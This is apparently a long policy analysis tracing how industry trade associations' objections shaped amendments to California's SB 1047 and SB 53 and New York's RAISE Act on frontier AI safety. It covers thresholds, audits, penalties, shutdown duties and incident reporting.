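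Evidence on the cost is limited. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) counted well over 1,000 state AI bills in 2025 and more than 100 that became law. Companies therefore have a lot to follow, but most of those laws would not apply to any one company. The best-known cost estimate is for privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, calculated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because privacy laws affect a huge number of ordinary businesses, while the frontier laws cover only a few companies.

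For those companies, New York's law sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's. Unlike California's, it also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years, and privately held ones must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more. Pozza and colleagues add that the new office can write further reporting rules, which could widen the gap. These requirements are a real burden, but for a company with more than $500 million in revenue they mostly mean extra filings. A developer that prepares its incident report within 72 hours for New York could send much the same document to California.

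In its *Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network applied the argument to startups, warning of a patchwork "for small developers to navigate". A startup that builds on another company's model has no duties as a frontier developer under the act. The network also thanked Hochul for amendments that recognised small companies' needs. Tech:NYC, which represents New York technology companies, instead welcomed the act's alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). States can therefore answer part of the objection by copying each other's definitions, deadlines and forms.

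Both state laws also allow for a federal rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers may then comply with the state law by following that standard. A developer that declares it will do so but fails to violates the state law. New York's office has a similar power. An association concerned only about duplicate reporting could ask legislators to make the designation automatic.

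Supporters of these bills mostly agree that a federal law would be better. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Assemblymember Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists". Industry associations would answer that a flawed state law can be worse than none. The dispute is therefore over what should apply until Congress acts, and the supporters' argument gets stronger each year that it doesn't.

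### The groups' record on federal bills

A reader can also check whether a group that prefers federal law has supported a federal bill when there was one. Privacy is the clearest test. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Groups Urge Congress to Beef Up Federal Data Privacy Power* (2024) reported on a coalition led by TechNet that wrote to a House committee in June 2024 about the American Privacy Rights Act, a draft national privacy law. The coalition said the bill "falls short of creating a uniform national standard" because it would not fully override state laws. The objection is consistent with the patchwork argument, since a federal law that left state laws in force might only add another set of rules.

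The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other groups opposed the bill "as drafted" for a different reason, arguing that it would limit common forms of advertising and give the Federal Trade Commission sweeping new powers. The committee cancelled its vote that month and the bill died. TechNet has since told the Senate that a national privacy law is essential to federal AI policy, noting that 20 states now have their own privacy laws.

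A group can sincerely want a federal law and still reject a bad one. But judging by the record, "wait for Congress" may mean waiting for a bill that overrides every state's law and is mild enough for the industry to accept. An association that uses this argument against a state AI bill should be able to name a federal bill it supports and the safety duties that bill contains.

### What a request to wait should contain

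A trade association that asks a state to wait should say what event the state would be waiting for, the date by which it should happen, and what follows if it doesn't. Legislators need the event to tell when the wait is over, the date to keep the wait from going on indefinitely, and the consequence so that something changes if the date passes. The letters on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act fall well short of this standard.

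| Letter | Event | Date | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition on SB 1047, May 2024 (SIIA) | NIST completes its work | None | Not addressed |
| Coalition on the RAISE Act, May 2025 | None; the bill is "premature" because supporters have not shown that benefits exceed costs | None | Not addressed |
| CCIA's *Comments on New York AB 6453 RAISE Act* (2025) | None; hold the bill "this session without a vote" | The next session, by implication | Not addressed |
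| AI Alliance's *Statement in Opposition to NY RAISE Act* (2025) | None; the bill is "not ready to move forward" | None | Offers to keep working with legislators |
| NetChoice, June 2025 | A federal approach, with no bill named | None | Not addressed |

The 2024 coalition came closest to setting a clear end point, because it named an agency and a task. But it did not identify which NIST document would count as complete, and NIST revises its guidance repeatedly. The May 2025 coalition's demand for proof that benefits exceed costs also has no clear end point, because opponents can always ask for more proof.

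An association could meet the test in a sentence or two. For example, it could propose that New York's reporting duty start on 1 January 2028, or earlier if a federal reporting rule takes effect, and that the duty apply in full in 2028 if no federal rule exists by then. If legislators put those terms in the bill, the duty would start unless they voted again to stop it. Colorado's legislators did vote again, postponing the start of SB 24-205 and then replacing it. If an association asks for a delay without giving a date, the committee can write back and ask for one.

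## Tracing one coalition's objections through SB 1047

SB 1047 is a good bill for a full test of the tracing method because the public record contains its successive versions and several statements by the same opponents. CalChamber's coalition letter of 26 March 2024, which CCIA, TechNet, SIIA and four other groups also signed, proposed no replacement wording, but it contains about fourteen complaints specific enough to trace from one version of the bill to the next.

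LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill: the text Senator Wiener introduced on 7 February, ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August, and the final copy sent to the governor. The changes that matter most here came in April, June and August. Anyone who compares only the April and August texts will mistake the June changes for August ones.

Some unofficial copies also omit the strike-through that marks deleted words. In one copy of the California Legislature's 16 April text, a developer "shall may determine" something before training, and a later version shows which word the Legislature kept.

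### Testing before training

The coalition's strongest objection was its "catch-22" argument. The March text required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination", which meant ruling out hazardous capabilities. The coalition argued that developers can learn a model's capabilities only by testing it, which they can't do until they have trained it. If they also needed the determination before training, they could never begin.

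The point about testing was sound, but a week later committee staff identified the flaw in the rest of the coalition's objection in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill only required a developer to "determine whether it can make" the determination, and staff thought most developers would find they couldn't. Those developers could still train the model under the bill's safeguards, then test it and make the determination afterwards.

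The bill also let a developer clear a model in advance if the model would perform worse on the relevant benchmarks than one that had already qualified, or than a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. A company catching up with its rivals might have used this route, but the company with the most capable model could not. A developer that cleared a model by honest mistake would still have complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements.

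A narrower version of the objection would have been right. The safety protocol had to name, before training, the specific tests and results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, and the developer could not train the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Both duties required the developer to predict the abilities of a model that did not exist yet. The coalition mentioned neither in its catch-22 argument.

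On 16 April, legislators replaced "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so that a developer could choose whether to seek the exemption. In an 8 May letter signed by SIIA and nine other groups, the coalition called the change "a distinction without a difference". They pointed out that the definition was the same and that a developer without the exemption had the same duties as before.

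They were almost entirely right. The only practical difference was that developers who expected to fail the test no longer had to go through it. But this reply undermines the March objection. The April text plainly let a developer train without the exemption, so if the two texts had the same effect, the March text had allowed it too. The coalition dropped the catch-22 passage from its May letter without saying so, but kept an opening sentence stating that developers had to make a positive safety determination before training. CalChamber repeated that claim on its website on 9 August.

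The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already abolished the exemption in June and placed the risk assessment after training, before a developer used or released the model, according to its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). This ended the argument about determinations, but companies behind the frontier now had to meet the full set of duties.

An August amendment addressed the narrower problem. Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it "might not be possible to specify tests upfront". He was writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Developers would instead record their specific tests before releasing a model. The bill's final text still required a safety protocol and a general testing procedure before training, but it did not ban training.

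### The perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division

The perjury clause covered a developer's reasons for clearing a model and, for any other model, a yearly certification signed by the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior. The coalition objected that nobody could be certain enough to sign. Legislators kept the clause through the Senate's vote in May and most of the Assembly's hearings. In the August amendments, 142 days after the coalition's letter, they replaced it with a signed statement to the attorney general. Calvin described the result as "no new criminal liability", although existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied.

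The coalition also objected to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the Department of Technology that would have reviewed certifications and issued safety guidance. The coalition warned that the division's standards could conflict with federal ones. Legislators at first expanded the division's role instead. By the end of April they had told it to publish guidance on thresholds by July 2026. In June they moved it to another agency, put it under a five-member board, let it change the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, and had it accredit the auditors whose approval developers would need from 2028.

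In August legislators removed the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill. Calvin attributed the decision to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". But legislators gave the division's three most important functions (updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) to the existing Government Operations Agency, and they enlarged the board to nine members. The coalition succeeded in its objection to a new body but mostly failed to stop the state from setting standards.

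In its May letter, the coalition also made a new, more practical suggestion about the division. It argued that companies should keep sensitive documents themselves because a state archive would be less secure. The final text did much of this by having developers keep the full safety protocol and show it to the attorney general on request. Developers would also have to publish a redacted copy, which the coalition had not asked for. A researcher who followed only the objections in the March letter would miss this exchange.

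Opponents then directed their objections at the agency that inherited the powers. In a joint veto request that August, NetChoice (2024), Chamber of Progress and six other groups complained that the bill tied its thresholds to average market prices for cloud computing, which are hard to determine because large customers negotiate their own terms. They concluded that developers would depend on "regulatory whim". However, the bill let developers estimate the cost themselves, provided the estimate was reasonable. The agency could change the number of computing operations that brought a model under the bill, but only legislators could change the $100 million minimum cost.

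### Which models the bill covered

Senate staff shared the coalition's concern about the "similar performance" test, which extended the bill to models that matched a large 2024 model on benchmarks. They asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, and Wiener promised to work on the definition.

Wiener kept the promise on 5 June. The California Legislature's text of that date deleted the performance test and added the $100 million minimum. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that he made that week's changes to address industry groups' concerns. This is good evidence of his motive, but the article doesn't identify the groups. The coalition later complained that the bill relied on computing power and cost "rather than capability". Deleting the test the coalition had criticised strengthened this later complaint, because the test was the only part of the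 definition based on what a model could do.

The coalition also wrote that the definition covered "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". That overstated the burden on customers. By April at the latest, the bill applied its training duties only to models that were not derivatives of others, and it excluded end users and companies that built applications on someone else's model. The bill's real gap was that it set no point at which a heavily modified copy stopped being the original developer's responsibility.

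Legislators tried three rules for when a company that fine-tuned a model would take over the original developer's duties. The 5 June text set the threshold at 25 per cent of the computing used to train the original. Later that month they replaced it with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August they added a minimum cost of $10 million. Suppose a company used 4 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model that had taken 2 × 10^26 to train. Under the 25 per cent rule, the threshold was 5 × 10^25, so the original developer would still have been responsible for the copy. Under the fixed figure, the fine-tuning company would have taken over the duties. The fixed figure was also easier to apply, because the company did not need to know how much computing the original developer had used.

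At $1 for every 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the $10 million minimum would have mattered only if prices fell by two-thirds or the agency lowered the number of operations. Calvin presented the minimum as a permanent protection for open-source developers, since no agency could change it.

### Cloud customers and shutdown

SB 1047 required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. Operators also had to assess whether these customers intended to "deploy" such a model. The coalition objected to making operators collect personal data and predict customers' plans. It also asked who "operates" a cluster, since one company may own the machines, another the software that runs them, and a third the rented portion.

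In June legislators changed "deploy" to "train". This narrowed the question and made it easier for an operator to judge, because training a covered model takes an enormous amount of computing at once. The final version let an operator accept a company's contact details in place of an individual's and capped the penalty for a first violation of these rules at $50,000. Legislators never defined "operates".

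The shutdown duty changed in a similar way. In March the coalition said the duty would discourage developers from publishing their models, since they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. The 5 June text excluded copies that people obtained under standard, non-negotiated licences, which would include most open-source licences. Later in June legislators simplified this by limiting the duty to models and copies the developer controls. The final text also told developers to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

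Cloud operators still had to be able to shut down computing that a customer was using to train or run models, so a customer could reasonably worry about a shutdown even after legislators had settled the question for open models.

### What the coalition obtained

The table marks an objection as fully granted if the feature the coalition criticised was gone from the final text, and as partly granted if a narrower or weaker form remained.

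| Objection, March 2024 | Main changes | Granted | Coalition's later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must rule out hazards before training | Made optional in April, abolished in June; specific tests moved to before release in August | In whole | "Distinction without a difference" in May; acknowledged in August |
| Certification under penalty of perjury | Replaced by a signed statement in August | In whole | Acknowledged in August |
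| "Similar performance" test is unclear | Deleted in June | In whole | Complained in August that the definition ignored capability |
| Incident reports depend on an undefined word, "unsafe", and on monitoring all later uses | Word deleted and reports limited to copies the developer controls, by June | In whole | Repeated in May; absent in August |
| "Hazardous capability" is too vague | Term and "margin for safety" dropped in June; harms of "comparable severity" kept | In part | Called the harms too broad in August |
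| Developers must follow unclear outside guidance | List shortened in April; final text required developers only to consider it | In part | Repeated in May; absent in August |
| Fine-tuning brings customers under the bill | Dividing line set in June; minimum cost added in August | In part | Objected in August to liability for others' modified models |
| Shutdown duty discourages open models | Limited in June to models the developer controls | In part | Repeated in May; August complaint concerned cloud computing |
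| Cloud operators must check customers and be able to shut down | "Deploy" changed to "train" in June; less personal data required | In part | Repeated in August |
| New Frontier Model Division | Abolished in August; main powers moved | In part | Asked in May for federal and international standards to prevail |
| Harsh civil penalties and deletion of models | Punitive damages added in April; penalties tied to computing cost in June and to harm or imminent risk in August | In part | Said in May that the April change made matters worse |
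| Developers answer for users' misuse | Limited in August to harm the model caused or materially enabled | In part | "Untenable liability risks" in August |
| Compute threshold will go out of date and equates size with risk | Agency allowed to update the number from 2027 | In part | Repeated the point about size in August |
| The federal government should act instead | None that met the objection | No | Repeated in May and August |

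Legislators fully met four of the fourteen objections and partly met nine. The total depends on how a reader divides the letter into objections, and the partial changes varied widely in importance. For example, the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning was a small concession, while removing penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor imminent risk was a large one.

Legislators changed thirteen of the fourteen provisions that the March letter criticised and three of the five that it did not. Of the other five, they removed a requirement for uniform public prices, rewrote the whistleblower rules and reduced the public computing cluster to a plan that depended on future funding. They kept the figure of $500 million in damage and the 72-hour reporting deadline. The difference is consistent with the coalition's objections having mattered, but five provisions are a small baseline, and other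 people objected to many of the same clauses. According to Calvin, both startups and larger companies had complained about the pricing rule.

The coalition was right that some amendments went against it. The April changes authorised punitive damages and gave the division more duties. But the coalition overstated its case in May when it said that "none of these changes mitigate concerns we have raised." In March it had asked what would count as a "standards setting organization" whose guidance developers had to follow. Legislators removed that category in April, and the coalition left the question out of its May letter.

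### The floor alert and Anthropic's letters

In their floor alert of 23 August, CalChamber and its allies wrote that recent amendments "touched on certain concerns", such as the perjury penalty and the timing of training. But they said the amendments had not addressed "the vast majority" of the core concerns with the bill, and that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it.

A count of the objections doesn't support the phrase "vast majority", but the coalition may have given more weight to two basic complaints. It thought that the state should not regulate this subject separately from the federal government, and that a law should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the technology. Legislators could not have satisfied either complaint without abandoning the bill. Someone negotiating over the perjury clause or the division in spring 2024 had no written assurance that any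 concession would change the coalition's position.

The alert also quoted the rule on customers who intended to "deploy" a covered model, though legislators had replaced that wording two months earlier. It warned that the definition of critical harm included automated phishing campaigns, without mentioning that such a campaign would qualify only if it caused mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or comparably severe harm.

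Other opponents gave the changes more credit but reached the same conclusion. The groups that signed NetChoice's letter said supporters had adopted amendments "in good faith". In a 19 August letter to the Assembly speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged efforts to add "flexibility and clarity" but found substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated directly, handled its objections differently. On 23 July, it wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations committee with the position "support if amended" (Anthropic, 2024). Its proposed changes included limiting the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred and removing the Frontier Model Division. Legislators did both, at least in part, in the amendments of 15 August.

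On 21 August the company told Governor Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and the one it had proposed. It called the bill "substantially improved" and said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It added that it was not certain of this, and it did not describe its new position as full support.

Anthropic and the coalition had both objected to the division, but the same amendment that helped to change Anthropic's opinion did not change the coalition's. Anthropic's response shows that a company with serious objections could list its terms and then report how far legislators had met them. It does not prove that the coalition was bargaining in bad faith, because Anthropic had started closer to the bill.

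The dates also make it harder to credit the coalition with the August amendments. It had been asking since March for the perjury clause and the division to be removed, but the changes came 23 days after Anthropic's letter, though the Appropriations committee often amends bills at that point in the session. Calvin credited conversations with industry, academic and open-source stakeholders in general.

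### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Two arguments in his veto message closely match the coalition's. The coalition had written in March that the bill equated a model's size with its risk, and Newsom warned that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". The coalition had also objected to regulating the technology instead of its high-risk applications, and Newsom wrote that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

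Newsom rejected some of the coalition's other arguments. The coalition wanted to leave the subject to the federal government, but he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. NetChoice and its co-signatories had called the harms "entirely theoretical", but Newsom disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He did not rely on the objections to third-party liability, customer checks or the shutdown duty.

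The two arguments Newsom accepted had been in the coalition's letter since March, and no amendment had fully answered either. The coalition may have influenced him, but academics and members of Congress had also lobbied against the bill, and many people were making the point about small models.

His stated reasons for the veto are harder to interpret because a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and applies whether or not a company uses its model in a high-risk setting. SB 53 leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers, which were among the provisions the coalition had fought hardest. Those provisions may therefore have mattered more to the veto than his message indicates.

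## How SB 53 and the RAISE Act were narrowed

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law, but each lost provisions that its author had proposed or accepted. Trade associations had objected to many of those provisions, but the evidence that they caused the cuts varies from one change to the next. In some cases, an official stated why legislators made a change. In others, an association had requested the change in a letter, though other people may have requested it too. Some changes came after associations sent letters that did not include such a request, so only the dates connect the two.

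### SB 53 between July and September 2025

SB 53 was at its strictest after 16 July, when the Assembly's privacy committee heard it. The amendments at that stage (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) added yearly outside audits from 2030, fines of up to $10 million and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers. They also included one large concession, limiting the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue to avoid burdening startups.

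Most of the cuts to SB 53 came in two rounds. The 2 September version, which followed the Appropriations committee's vote, no longer required audits and had a revenue floor of $500 million. It still let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature. Legislators removed that power in the 5 September version.

Floor analyses can be unreliable evidence for dates because staff reuse old text. This one describes the penalty as unspecified, though legislators had filled in the amounts in July, and its summary includes a rule from SB 1047 about the customers of computing clusters. It therefore doesn't establish whether the fines were lowered on 2 or 5 September.

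For the 11 September hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen changes that had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The table compares each change with the closest request among four sources: the CalChamber coalition's letter of 12 July, a Chamber of Progress letter that staff quoted in July, CTA's objection to the audits on 12 August, and BSA's letter of 21 August.

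| Change by 5 September | Closest earlier request | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits dropped | CTA and BSA objected to them | Close |
| Revenue floor raised from $100 million to $500 million | None; the coalition opposed any test of developer size | None |
| Models below the compute threshold excluded | Coalition: define "frontier" and do not cover every large foundation model | Partial |
| Attorney general's power to update definitions replaced by yearly advice to the Legislature | Coalition: no unchecked power for the attorney general | Close |
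| Definitions merged and narrowed | Coalition: unify three overlapping terms | Close |
| Exemptions added for public information, federal activity and falls in share value | Coalition asked for the first two | Close, except for share value |
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports simplified | Coalition: less detail, and let developers use existing model cards | Close |
| Some incidents reportable only if they cause harm | BSA: harmless access to model weights should not count | More than asked |
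| Good-faith, reasonable statements exempt from the ban on false statements | Coalition: punish only intentional or reckless ones | Partial |
| Maximum fine cut from $10 million to $1 million | None | None |
| Contractors removed from whistleblower protection | Coalition: do not define contractors as employees | More than asked |
| Local rules on frontier models overridden | None | None |
| Risk assessments of internal use sent to the state in confidence | Coalition: more confidentiality in general | Partial |

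Ten of the thirteen changes resemble a group's written request. Staff attributed all thirteen to the opposition without saying who had raised which concern, so the letters are the only way to check the attribution of each one.

### Requests that legislators met

The closest match in wording is in the exemptions. In July the coalition wanted the definition of catastrophic risk to exclude federal operations, publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution", blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats. Legislators exempted the first three and kept extortion, theft and cyberattacks as covered harms.

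Senator Wiener may have restored two of these exemptions from his own 2024 bill, SB 1047, rather than taken them from the coalition's list. As passed, SB 1047 already exempted public information and harm to which a model had not materially contributed. Its definition of harm had no equivalent to the exemption for lawful federal activity, so that exemption is better evidence that somebody acted on the coalition's list.

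The attorney general's power to update definitions is a clearer case. The coalition had argued that the attorney general lacked expertise and that the Legislature should not give away its authority. On 7 August the bill's sponsors defended the power in a letter to the Appropriations committee, saying that it followed the advice of Governor Newsom's working group (Encode, 2025). Four weeks later legislators replaced the power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. Because the sponsors had just defended the power, its removal was probably a concession rather than a drafting choice.

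Legislators went beyond the coalition's written request on contractors. The July text protected freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members by defining them as employees. The coalition objected that this could cause confusion later about who counts as an employee, and suggested the term "covered person", which could include both employees and contractors. Legislators instead removed contractors from the section. Committee staff pointed out that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would have no protection under it. Legislators also limited the section to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

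The audits drew the most direct opposition. In July, staff had already considered the argument that few qualified auditors existed, and their answer was the 2030 start date. BSA acknowledged the delay but doubted that the market would be ready even then. It also worried that auditors would see trade secrets and personal data, and recommended that companies assess themselves internally. Legislators dropped the audits rather than write confidentiality rules or make the start date depend on professional standards for auditors.

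The working group's report can't explain the decision to cut the audits, because the group had favoured independent evaluation. Cost to the state doesn't seem to explain it either. Developers would have paid the auditors, and the Appropriations committee's estimate, published by the California Legislature, does not list the audits as a separate expense. The July letter from the coalition led by CalChamber is not evidence that the coalition caused the cut, because it sent the letter four days before the committee added the audits.

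The coalition also wanted less detailed disclosure. The July text required developers to describe their testing, safeguards and cybersecurity "in specific detail", which the coalition compared to a bank posting the location of its security cameras online. Under the enacted law, a large developer describes how it "approaches" each subject and publishes summaries of its risk assessments, which it may include in its existing system card for a model. The coalition thanked legislators for these changes in September.

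Legislators only partly granted the coalition's request on false statements. The coalition wanted to penalize only intentional false statements, or at most reckless ones. That would have exempted a developer that carelessly ignored obvious test results and sincerely announced that its model couldn't help anyone make a weapon. The enacted exemption covers a statement only if it is reasonable as well as honest.

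The July version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. As a concession, legislators changed this to a requirement to send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The coalition then called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal the summaries. The concern about theft is reasonable, but the objection to the schedule overlooked that developers could set a different one.

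### Changes that no letter requested

None of the letters in the table asked for a higher revenue floor, and the coalition's complaint about developer size was an argument against one. Chamber of Progress criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs, but the July text had no such threshold.

Legislators raised the revenue threshold as part of a new two-level system, so the effect of the change depends on a company's revenue. Among developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, one with $50 million in annual revenue had no duties as a large developer under the July version, but under the enacted law it must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. A developer with $300 million went from the full set of duties to only those lighter ones, and a developer with $2 billion still has the full set. Legislators answered a small part of the coalition's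 complaint that the bill ignored small developers, but they made company size matter more for the remaining duties.

The lower maximum fine also helps industry less than it appears to. In July, legislators had divided violations into levels according to whether the developer knew of the violation and whether it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, but the enacted law has a single maximum.

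| Violation by a large developer | Maximum in July | Maximum as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no danger | $10,000; for a first violation, nothing if fixed within 30 days of notice | $1 million |
| Knowing but no danger, or unknowing but dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

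The maximum fine fell only for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations. For minor violations it rose a hundredfold, to $1 million, although a court would be unlikely to impose that much for a late document. The July text also contained a limited right to cure, which let a company that had missed a deadline avoid a fine by publishing the document within 30 days. The coalition had asked for 60 days, but the right was later removed altogether. A company worried about clerical mistakes would therefore have been better off with the July version. In September the coalition complained about the $1 million fine for a paperwork error and the lack of a right to cure, both of which resulted from the simpler penalty.

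The rule that overrides local regulation fits the associations' patchwork argument, but no letter in the table includes a request for it or for the clause that excludes falls in share value from the $1 billion damage threshold. Companies may have requested these changes in private meetings, or Wiener's staff may have thought of them.

### The governor's part in the changes

At the September hearing, two people who had worked on the bill explained the amendments more fully than committee staff had. Wiener said he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, one of the sponsors, said the final round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, meant to address "good faith concerns about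 large developers".

These accounts are consistent with what the staff wrote about the opposition. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so his advisers could insist on changes, which an association could not. The advisers may have been passing on companies' objections or raising their own.

The change in who receives incident reports suggests that the administration had its own interests. Under the July version of the bill, developers would have reported incidents to the attorney general, whom California's voters elect separately from the governor. Under the enacted law, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Technology advises on definitions. Both agencies are part of the governor's administration. BSA and the coalition had not asked for incident reports to go to a different office. Cost may have mattered too, since the Department of Justice, which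 the attorney general runs, had estimated that it would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year for its work under the bill.

The dates alone would be a poor guide to the coalition's influence. On 12 July the coalition called the definition of catastrophic risk too broad, partly because it covered harm to more than 100 people. Four days later the committee broadened it by lowering the number to 50. Legislators also strengthened the bill while narrowing it. The July text required large developers to write, implement and publish a safety protocol. By 2 September it also required them to comply with the protocol, which gave the state a clearer basis for penalising a company that did not do so.

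### Final positions on SB 53

The associations softened their opposition but did not withdraw it. CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, remained opposed unless amended. In their September letter, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet said the amendments had made "meaningful improvements". CalChamber's coalition had responded much less warmly to most of the changes to SB 1047. The three associations still wanted the bill to cover risky models from small developers and to state that a developer is not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. They also asked for wider grounds for redaction, a flexible reporting deadline and a 60-day right to cure. Legislators granted none of these requests in full, and the Assembly passed the bill the next day.

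Chamber of Progress, CTA, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and BSA (listed by the committee as the "Business Software Association") opposed the bill outright.

The California Senate's floor analysis, which lists positions that staff verified on 9 September, differs from the Assembly's record. It groups CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet together as opponents but omits Chamber of Progress, whose representative told the Assembly committee two days later that the group agreed with the other associations. It also omits Anthropic's support. Final positions are best checked in both documents.

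The hearing added almost nothing to the letters. CalChamber's witness thanked Wiener and referred the committee to the written objections, and TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress each endorsed the other groups' comments in a sentence or two. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked why the large platforms had taken no position of their own, and Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. Several of those companies are members of the associations, but because they took no position themselves, the public record doesn't show which amendments they most wanted. The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1.

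Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the list of supporters. It had not been on the July list, and in its letter it praised the confidential reporting of internal risk assessments, so its registered support was for the narrowed bill. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" it associated with SB 1047, and argued that without a law, laboratories might cut back their safety programmes to compete. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill. It already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so a law requiring its rivals to do the same would add relatively little to its own work.

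### The RAISE Act from March to June 2025

New York legislators narrowed the RAISE Act twice, first in the three months before they passed it and again after Governor Hochul signed it.

| | March 2025 print | Passed in June 2025 | Chapter amendment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5 per cent of computing cost | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15 per cent of computing cost | $30 million | $3 million |
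| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Harm by third parties | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Counts only if it was a probable, preventable result and the developer was a substantial factor | No separate rule |

The change from percentages to fixed amounts lowered the maximum penalty for some developers and raised it for others. The maximum for a first violation went from 5 per cent of the model's cost to $10 million, which are equal for a model that cost $200 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, the maximum fell from $50 million to $10 million. For one that cost $100 million, it doubled from $5 million. Fixed amounts favour the companies with the largest training budgets, whose spending was rising.

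The new test for third-party harm and the removal of the ban on liability waivers both match objections in the associations' letters. No official explained these changes the way California's staff explained theirs, so the evidence that the letters influenced the bill is that the changes match the requests and came soon after the letters.

California's committee staff are an unreliable source on this history. In their September comparison of the two bills, they wrote that the RAISE Act protected whistleblowers, with fines of $10,000 per violation. But they cited print A, and legislators had dropped the whistleblower section from the version that passed. Readers who use an analysis to compare states can avoid this error by checking which print of the bill it cites.

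### What New York took from SB 53

Hochul signed the June text in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to reduce the fines, create an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services and adopt a framework based on California's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the new article of law that carried out the agreement.

Most of the new article is copied, with small edits, from SB 53, which was already law. It lists the same ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, in the same order. The definition of catastrophic risk, the four kinds of critical safety incident, the $500 million revenue floor and the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith also match.

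New York legislators therefore adopted most of the concessions that California's had made in September, without anyone having to request them again in Albany. The new article exempts lawful federal activity and public information, and it counts theft of model weights as an incident only if the theft results in death or injury. Like California, New York also refused to add a 60-day right to cure or to stop relying on developer size.

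Moving to a revenue floor changed which developers have the full duties. The June text applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, whatever their revenue. It would have fully covered a startup that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue, which under the amendment has only the lighter duties of a small frontier developer. The June text also covered some models that developers distilled from a frontier model, and the amendment does not.

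Besides the 72-hour reporting deadline and the higher maximum fine for later violations, New York kept or added several stricter rules:

- Large developers must describe their practices "in detail", close to the wording that California removed after the coalition objected.
- The new office must agree to any alternative schedule for reporting on internal use. In California the developer chooses a reasonable one and informs the state.
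- Large developers must share the cost of running the office, and it can fine a company $1,000 for each day that a required disclosure statement is missing.

The daily fine is small for companies of this size, at $60,000 for a statement 60 days late, but the law also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. New York's law is weaker than California's in that it has no whistleblower section of its own.

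### The liability objections in New York

The amendment resolved most of the liability objections by removing the duty not to release an unreasonably risky model. The attorney general therefore doesn't have to prove that a third party's crime was probable or preventable, and NetChoice's complaint that nobody had defined "unreasonable risk" no longer applies. The state can fine a large developer for missing or false documents, unreported incidents and failure to follow the developer's own framework.

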